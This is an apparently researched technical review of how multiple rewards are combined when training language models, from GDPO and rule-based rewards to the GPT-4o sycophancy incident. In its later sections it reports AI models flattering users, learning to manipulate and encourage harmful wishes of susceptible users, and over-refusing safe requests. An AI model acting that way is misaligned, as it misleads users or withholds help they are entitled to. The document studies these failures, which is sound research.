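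The mathematics experiments used DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each trained for 500 steps on competition-level problems with 16 answers per problem. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. On the smallest model, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again and the longest response in each batch grew sharply, even though the average length score stayed near its maximum. GDPO continued to improve on both rewards. The GDPO paper calls GRPO's decline a partial training collapse and attributes it to inaccurate advantages, although the experiment does not isolate that cause.

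The trade-off is clearest on the hardest benchmark, problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The figures in brackets are the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

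GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. On these problems the length reward won under either method, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and GRPO in four.

The coding experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. With rewards for the share of tests passed and for length, GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks (65.8% against 63.2% on CodeContests). With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO did better on the other two rewards. On CodeContests, 15.8% of its responses were overlong, against 19.3% for GRPO, and 2.5% of its programs had errors, against 3.9%.

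Results from other groups are mixed. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained models to answer questions about images and found GDPO about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, returned to tool calling, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, smaller batches and a score for partly correct calls. With two rewards, accuracy on unseen prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO. With three, it was 0.397 for GRPO and 0.446 for GDPO, though GRPO's runs varied widely. With four, the two methods were about equal again. Olaleye and colleagues' setup also differed in giving the secondary rewards only when the accuracy reward was positive, which prevents many of the conflicts.

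### Why an easy reward crowds out a hard one, and how a condition helps

The two mathematics rewards had the same weight and scale, but the length reward rose first and lowered correctness. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model maximising whichever reward is easier. The covariance rule may explain this, because the answers to a hard problem are often all wrong, which leaves no correctness signal, while some may still be within the length limit and others over it.

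Modest changes to the reward weights had little effect. With the correctness weight fixed at 1, the team lowered the length weight on the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong responses on AIME shifted by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25.

The alternative was to make the length reward conditional, so that a response earns it only if the answer is also correct. At equal weights the totals are:

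| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards are separate, correctness and length rank a long correct answer and a short wrong one in opposite orders, and the two answers tie on total reward. The condition gives both answers a length reward of 0, so nothing opposes the correctness reward on that pair. Length then matters mainly for choosing among correct answers. Unlike a gate on the whole reward, the condition still lets a long correct answer earn credit.

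With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's score of 55.4% before training, and its share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and its share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Because the condition set which reward took priority, the weights also began to work as intended, for finer adjustment. Lowering the weight of the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses under both methods.

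### The hidden weights in separate standardisation

GDPO removes one set of implicit weights and brings in another. Olaleye and colleagues show that, with the standard deviations held fixed, its expected update increases

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_y[r_k(x,y)]\right]$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the spread of reward $k$ among the answers to prompt $x$. A reward that barely varies on a prompt gets a large weight there, until it stops varying altogether and drops out.

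Suppose that eight of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and only one, a correct answer, exceeds the length limit. Its standardised correctness score is +1, but its standardised length score is −3.87 because violations are rare in the group. GDPO adds these scores to get −2.87, compared with −0.74 for an answer that is short and wrong. GRPO would give both answers −0.88. Separate standardisation therefore discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as each short wrong one. This fits GDPO's very low rates of overlong responses in the mathematics experiments, where the length reward was nearly always 1.

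For pass/fail rewards and groups of four, the distortion is small because the spread is always 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero. The distortion can be larger for continuous rewards. Olaleye and colleagues used a length reward that could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it. When all four answers to a prompt earned it, GDPO scaled these trivial differences up to the size of a real difference in accuracy. They suggest that noise may have driven part of GDPO's updates, though they did not test this separately.

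Work on single rewards supports the same conclusion. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), skipping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a preference model, but had little effect when the reward was sparse and free of noise. The division helps when small differences in reward are real and harms when they are noise, so standardising a preference model's reward by itself is probably riskier than doing the same with a test suite's.

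GRPO applies the nominal weights to rewards in their original units, while GDPO applies them to standardised scores, so neither method is neutral. Either could match the developers' intention, depending on what they meant the weights to measure.

### Methods that followed GDPO

Some successors to GDPO change how it standardises rewards. Bai and colleagues at Meituan found that in groups with outliers or lopsided scores, GDPO often concentrates most of the update on one answer. Their method puts each reward's scores on a common scale that compresses large gaps. It then whitens the scores, which removes correlations between rewards, so that two rewards measuring much the same thing don't count twice. They used the method in training LongCat-Flash and report better instruction following and writing, with reasoning and coding broadly unchanged.

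Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards of weights $a>b>0$, the effective weight of the second becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^*=\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

This happened in training on school mathematics problems. Correctness had weight 1, and a format reward, conditional on correctness, had weight 0.3. With these weights, whitening makes the effective format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. Because of the condition, the correlation was about 0.98 early in training, which gives effective weights of 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while correctness rose, even though the stated format weight was positive throughout. A conditional reward and whitening can each be sensible alone but produce this result together.

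Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the influence of the easy reward by multiplying each weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range. The length reward therefore loses influence as it approaches its maximum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on correctness and length and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. It scored 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO, 42.6% after GDPO and 49.9% with their method at $\gamma=0.75$. Of the seven training methods compared, only theirs improved on the untrained model's accuracy. Its responses averaged 856 tokens, against 487 for GDPO and 2,212 for the untrained model, so part of its accuracy gain over GDPO came from giving up some brevity. The rule also doesn't account for whether a reward can still improve,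 so a flawed reward that stalls at half its range keeps much of its weight.

Other methods address the cancellation that remains under GDPO. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discards any answer whose separate advantages have opposite signs or, in a milder version, any answer whose advantages mostly cancel. It also shrinks the update on prompts where few answers remain. If one patch passes the tests and another follows the written rule, but neither does both, the strict version discards both patches, so how often the model writes each one still depends on earlier training. The paper reports gains over GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on helpfulness and safety. In the comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues, however, the method reached 39.5%, below GDPO.

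Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, keep the rewards apart for longer. They compute a separate gradient for each reward and combine the gradients only when updating the weights. If the gradient $g_a$ of a secondary reward points against the gradient $g_p$ of the primary one, they replace it with

$$\tilde g_a=g_a-\frac{g_p\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\,g_p$$

The method subtracts the part of the secondary gradient that opposes the primary reward and keeps the rest. When the rewards have equal priority, it applies the same projection in both directions. It also adjusts two gradients that agree, so that the longer one doesn't dominate the sum.

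When used to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for helpfulness and safety, ORPG averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO and 5.11 and 6.41 for GRPO. Most of the improvement came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed, and handling conflicts added less. In mathematics, ORPG had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, 66.7%, and gave shorter responses than the untrained model. But it compared lengths only among correct answers, while the other methods used the plain length reward, so some of its lead may come from that difference rather than from how it handles gradients.

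### A word game in which one rule hid another

All these methods rely on differences in reward between answers. *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR* (Rho, 2025) describes a small case in which no such difference appeared. Players must reply with a noun that begins with the last syllable of the previous word. Korean has an initial-sound rule that changes certain syllables at the start of a word, so a reply to a word ending in *ryeok* may begin with *yeok*.

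Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving 1 point if the first syllable matched exactly and a second point if the matching word was also a noun. On prompts where the initial-sound rule applied, the model kept repeating the unchanged syllable, producing words that don't exist. All its answers got the same reward, so training had no signal for the rule, and changing the sizes of the rewards made no difference. The scoring was also wrong for these cases, because a real noun beginning with *yeok* would have earned 0, less than the invented word.

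Rewarding the changed syllable corrected the scoring, but errors on the initial-sound rule did not begin to fall until about halfway through the 4,000 training steps. The model learned much faster when Rho trained it first on only the prompts where that rule applied, and then on all of them. The model was already producing answers that followed this harder rule when the easier reward returned. It never learned another rule, against repeating a word. Rho guesses that the model hardly ever repeated a word during training, so the penalty rarely applied.

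### The same sub-goals under preference training and reinforcement learning

*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared two training methods for voice agents that reason while the user is still talking. The agents' goals conflict by design, because most replies should be brief but a question that needs several tool calls in a row calls for a longer, more thorough one. Li and Shi trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 checkpoint. They trained one with direct preference optimisation, on pairs that favoured the less talkative of two correct answers, and the other with GRPO, on a reward that varied by task. The GRPO reward favoured thoroughness on multi-step questions and rewarded brevity only where it did no harm.

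Preference training improved ordinary turn-by-turn answers and multiple-choice questions but reduced accuracy on multi-step questions by nearly a third. GRPO improved every measure of correctness that Li and Shi compared. They conclude that preference optimisation can only trade conflicting sub-goals against each other. The experiment does not establish this, because the two copies of the model received different information as well as different training methods. The preference pairs favoured brevity everywhere, but GRPO's reward contained an exception for multi-step questions. Preference pairs that favoured the more thorough answer on those questions might have taught the exception too.

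In the same project, the developers left timing out of the first version of the reward, which covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity. Before reinforcement learning, if the user named the subject early, as in a request about the weather in Denver, the agent always called a tool before the user had finished speaking. After training with this reward, it did so in only 21% of such cases. When the developers added a term for timing and trained again, the figure rose to 61%, with overall correctness unchanged.

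## Written rules and human preferences inside a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on one score per answer, which a reward model produces. If developers build both written rules and human preferences into that score, combining them settles many of the conflicts before policy training starts. Some reward models add rule scores to a preference score, with explicit weights. Others are single networks trained on labels from people who applied different criteria, and these have no stated weights.

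### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to make a chatbot refuse unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones. It starts with a preference model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and adds terms for written rules to that model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{pref}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

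Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model grader's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The other features are estimates of how likely the answer is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.

To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The written policy determines how the answers should rank. For each pair in which it ranks $y_a$ above $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

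$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

which is zero only if the better answer leads by at least 1.

This makes the rules win by design. Suppose the preference model scores a dangerous answer 4 and the correct refusal 1. The loss on that pair reaches zero only if the rule terms favour the refusal by at least 4, so a stronger preference for the dangerous answer pushes the fit towards larger rule weights. The preference model still decides between answers that the rules rank equally. But the same weights have to serve many prompts, so an answer with an unusually high preference score could still outrank a compliant one. The method also depends on the grader's accuracy. On a set of statements that researchers labeled by hand, the largest grader judged 94% correctly and the smallest only 44%.

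The team compared three large models, using people to judge the answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the helpfulness-only model is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The difference is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 86% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 95% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 99% for the one trained with human comparisons. The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe than the one trained with human comparisons, but it made far fewer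 needless refusals.

The size of the rule weights mattered as well as their order. In tests on a smaller model, evenly spaced weights set by hand produced refusals in the ideal style 3% of the time. Multiplying these weights by ten raised this to 68%, and fitted weights gave 77%. The enlarged weights made the model safer than the fitted weights did, but also made it refuse more safe requests.

An accidental imbalance in the human safety comparisons had first decided the same conflict in favor of refusal. Mu and colleagues had asked annotators for varied answers without saying how often the answers to safe requests should include a bad refusal. Only a third of these sets of answers included one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up 1% of the preference data, yet the resulting policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. The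 team discovered this only after reinforcement learning, then added low-ranked refusals to the data and trained the model that appears in the table.

OpenAI later combined the scores differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training used for GPT-5, in which the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clear violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A borderline violation can still get a higher reward than a fully compliant answer if it is more helpful. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.6 gets 0.6, while a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5.

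### How pooled labels can produce a ranking that nobody holds

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains one set of comparisons labeled for helpfulness and another labeled for harmlessness. A preference model trained on both is given the winning answer but not the criterion the labeler applied. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context."

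Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model could respond with full instructions, a safe alternative or a bare refusal. Labelers judging helpfulness rank the answers in that order, while labelers judging harmlessness put the safe alternative first, the refusal second and the instructions last. Each group supplies half the labels for every pair of answers.

| Pair | Helpfulness labelers choose | Harmlessness labelers choose | Pooled labels |
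|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or alternative | Instructions | Alternative | 50% each |
| Instructions or refusal | Instructions | Refusal | 50% each |
| Alternative or refusal | Alternative | Alternative | 100% alternative |

Fitting the usual preference model to these labels gives scores of 0.76 for the alternative, 0 for the instructions and −0.76 for the refusal. Neither group holds this ranking. The labelers split evenly between the instructions and the refusal, but the fitted model predicts that people would choose the instructions 68% of the time, because the instructions sometimes beat the alternative and the refusal never does. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the gap, multiplying the odds of instructions over refusal by about 1,900 at $\beta=0.1$, according to the log-odds formula.

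The general result concerns a preference model that can give each answer any score. When the candidates are sampled equally often, setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over the other answers and $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of labels that prefer $y$ to $z$. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the scores rank answers by their average share of wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version of this proof and trace the result through decades of work on voting. Voting theorists know the rule as the Borda count. In the example, the averages are 75% for the alternative, 50% for the instructions and 25% for the refusal.

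The mix of labels therefore works like a set of weights. In the example, the pooled ranking matches the helpfulness labelers' ranking if more than two-thirds of the labels are for helpfulness, and the harmlessness labelers' ranking if fewer than a third are. If the share is between a third and two-thirds, the pooled ranking matches neither group's.

An answer's rank also depends on which other answers are in the comparison set. Suppose developers add two rude refusals, which both groups rank just below the bare refusal. The bare refusal's average rises to 62.5%, which puts it above the instructions, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar sensitivity to near-duplicates, which are common when developers sample candidate answers from a language model.

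Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. A labeler who thinks the instructions could get someone killed counts the same as one who finds the refusal slightly unhelpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always use such labels to recover how responses rank by average benefit.

In the example, everyone preferred the alternative to the refusal, and the pooled scores kept that order. But real networks cannot score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the weights can reverse even a unanimous preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that the loss can be reweighted to prevent this.

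Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on HH-RLHF by training one preference model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmfully. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 4% and the combined model on 25%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model judged helpfulness with 68% accuracy, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model.

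Their remedy was to train a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Using the low end of that range penalises answers on which the criteria disagree. This cut the share of jailbreaks on which one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method works without a record of which criterion each labeler used, but choosing the low end is a decision to favour whichever criterion scores an answer lowest.

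### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one network

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) of the University of Copenhagen examined how one network handles both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each as a reward model in three ways: on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both. They ran each combination of model and training data three times, producing 54 reward models.

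On new comparisons of the kind they were trained on, the helpfulness models averaged 71.2% accuracy, the harmlessness models 71.8% and the mixed models 67.3%. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' shortfall shrank with size, from about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion, but GPT-2 showed no such trend. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the limited capacity of small networks, and it could be slight in the larger reward models that companies use.

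Results on outside benchmarks show more clearly which objective prevailed and where. Each figure is the share of cases in which the reward model gave the right answer the highest score.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Offensive requests to refuse | 19% | 99% | 87% |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
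| Safe requests that look unsafe | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The mixed models ended up with priorities that nobody had chosen. They favored helpfulness on ordinary instructions and harmlessness on offensive requests, but on dangerous requests they scored the wrong answer higher more than half the time.

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured "retention", the share of cases that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one single-objective model got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These results are better than they seem, because two models that usually disagree will between them get nearly every case right. Retention therefore ends up close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy, which was 50% and 61% on the same groups of tests.

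To find out where the objectives interfere, the study identified the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network) with the highest average activation on each objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons spread across layers in the same way.

The first intervention set chosen neurons to zero. In harmlessness models, removing the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In helpfulness models, removing the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons supporting one objective reduce performance on the other. But most of the large changes moved accuracy towards 50%, from above or below. Shrinking the model's scores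 would have the same effect, and the study found that removal did push scores closer to zero.

In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons specific to either objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is larger, about twice the size of either of the others if the overlap is exactly 50%, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole effect.

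The second intervention is a better test of conflict. It replaced the shared neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from a helpfulness model, and separately with those from a harmlessness model. Each test scored +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, too close to zero to show much, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The study did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so it does not show how the conflict would affect a chatbot.

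### ENCORE: weighting rules by the spread of their ratings

Scoring each rule separately avoids hiding the criteria in one label, but developers must then decide how much each rule counts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *ENCORE* to base the weights on how a judge's ratings are distributed. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate answers from 0 to 1 on each of ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and not stereotyping. The answers came from about 70,000 human comparisons in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

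For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

$$H_k=-\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s)$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of answers that received rating $s$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. They also measured each rule's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher rating to the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. The extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), reports −0.89 for twenty rules and a smaller judge.

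The method gives rule $k$ the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=2$ by default, so one extra unit of entropy cuts a rule's weight by about 39% relative to the others. A reward model using these weights reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 85.5% with equal weights. About three-quarters of the gain came from one of the five subsets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

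Li and colleagues suggest that a high-entropy rule is close to random guessing, and they prove that training on preference labels would give such a rule almost no weight. But the proof assumes that the rule does not rate preferred answers above rejected ones, which high entropy alone does not imply. A rule that gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 has more entropy than a rule that gives every answer 0.9, but only the first separates preferred answers from rejected ones. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding about these rules and judges, and it may not hold for others.

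### Letting preferences decide which rules count

ENCORE calculates its weights without preference labels, but the argument for those weights is that low-entropy rules agree with the labels. One objection is that developers write some rules because people's preferences are wrong. Mu and colleagues found that when users mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. A rule against assuming the user's country would disagree with those labels in the cases where it was needed. Weighting rules by agreement would reduce that rule's influence and give more influence to rules that repeat what annotators already like.

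A rule can disagree with preferences because the judge applies it badly. The rule with notably high entropy in ENCORE requires the answer to "condemn violence". Many answers have nothing to do with violence, so the judge may have had no sensible way to rate them. If those ratings are arbitrary, giving them more weight would not enforce the rule.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, support this reply with evidence that does not rely on preferences. They used labels for whether each answer actually satisfied each criterion, and ranked answers by how many criteria they satisfied. A criterion's influence depends on score differences as well as its weight, so a criterion the judge is unsure about counts for less even when the weights are equal.

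Rankings got worse when the scores were rescaled so that the average gap between answers that satisfy a criterion and answers that don't was the same for every criterion. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gap enlarges the judge's errors, much as GDPO can enlarge trivial differences in reward. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

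There is good reason to give unreliable ratings less weight, but developers can measure reliability separately from agreement with preferences. OpenAI's team, for example, tuned its grader on 518 answers that researchers had labeled for whether each statement was true. If a grader passes such a check and the rule still disagrees with the preference labels, the conflict is real, and developers can't use entropy to settle it.

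OpenAI's method and a method that learns rule weights from preference labels can use the same weighted sum, but a conflict between the rules and human preferences has opposite effects on their weights. OpenAI fitted the weights to a ranking taken from its written policy, so the rules needed more weight when the preference model favoured violations. If the weights are fitted to preference labels instead, the same disagreement reduces the weight on the rules.

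## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings against the main reward

In April 2025, users' approval outweighed a written rule against flattery in ChatGPT, one of the world's most widely used chatbots. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a milder example. One user, as a joke, asked for an opinion on opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential".

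Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

In its May 2 post, OpenAI said the update combined the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other candidate improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data. The company believes that together these changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post does not define this primary signal.

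OpenAI made three decisions that favoured the flattering model. It trained with a mix of rewards that allowed flattery to grow, chose launch evaluations that didn't measure sycophancy, and released the model despite some testers' unease. Only the choice of rewards affected the model's weights, but the other two decisions determined whether it reached the public.

### How two useful rewards can fail together

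OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and it can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the candid answer higher by 0.5. The developers add a reward for user ratings and another for warmth, each of which scores the flattering answer higher by 1. The weights always sum to 1, so a new reward takes its weight from the main one. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds formula gives these results:

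| Weights | Net reward for candour | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main 1 | +0.5 | 0.7% |
| Main 0.8, ratings 0.2 | +0.2 | 12% |
| Main 0.8, warmth 0.2 | +0.2 | 12% |
| Main 0.6, ratings 0.2, warmth 0.2 | −0.1 | 73% |

When only one of the new rewards is added, the candid answer stays well ahead. If that reward also improves answers to other prompts, developers could reasonably judge it beneficial. When both are added, the flattering answer wins, partly because the new rewards favour it and partly because the main reward's contribution has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. If the developers had kept the main reward's weight at 1 and added the new rewards to it, the net reward would have been +0.1 and the flattering share 27%.

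Testing the combined model can reveal this reversal if one of the tests counts flattering answers, but testing each change separately against the old mix cannot.

### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no reward weights and no comparison between models trained with and without the ratings reward, so its account supports the claim that the ratings were a cause but doesn't show how large their effect was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But this describes the same internal investigation, so it adds little independent evidence.

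The ratings reward probably doesn't explain all the flattery, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that more than one recent update had made the chatbot annoyingly flattering. It is also unclear whether the use of ratings was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while the later post calls the reward an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

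The closest published experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart reaction, and used the prediction as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. They then tested the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

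| Weight of heart reward | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. The models became more cheerful, and the one trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no apparent reason. It had learned to say goodbye because users often give hearts to friendly farewells.

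The results fit OpenAI's idea of a weakened main reward. Helpfulness kept its nominal weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight dropped from 70% to 54% in the most extreme version. Helpfulness fell even though it and hearts generally rose and fell together. Meta used separate prompts for each reward, so the rewards conflicted through the model's shared parameters and not over the same answers. The experiment measured tone, helpfulness and safety, not agreement with users' mistakes. But the heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

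### Whether people and preference models favour agreement

OpenAI's explanation also requires that users reward flattery, and earlier research suggested that they do. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as using drugs, when users rewarded this. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest.

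More recent work finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

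| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Much of the average preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims matters most here because its judges were ordinary chatbot users, like the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that preference data is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. The differences in the table are compatible with this conjecture but don't test it, because the datasets also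 differ in their questions, instructions and answers.

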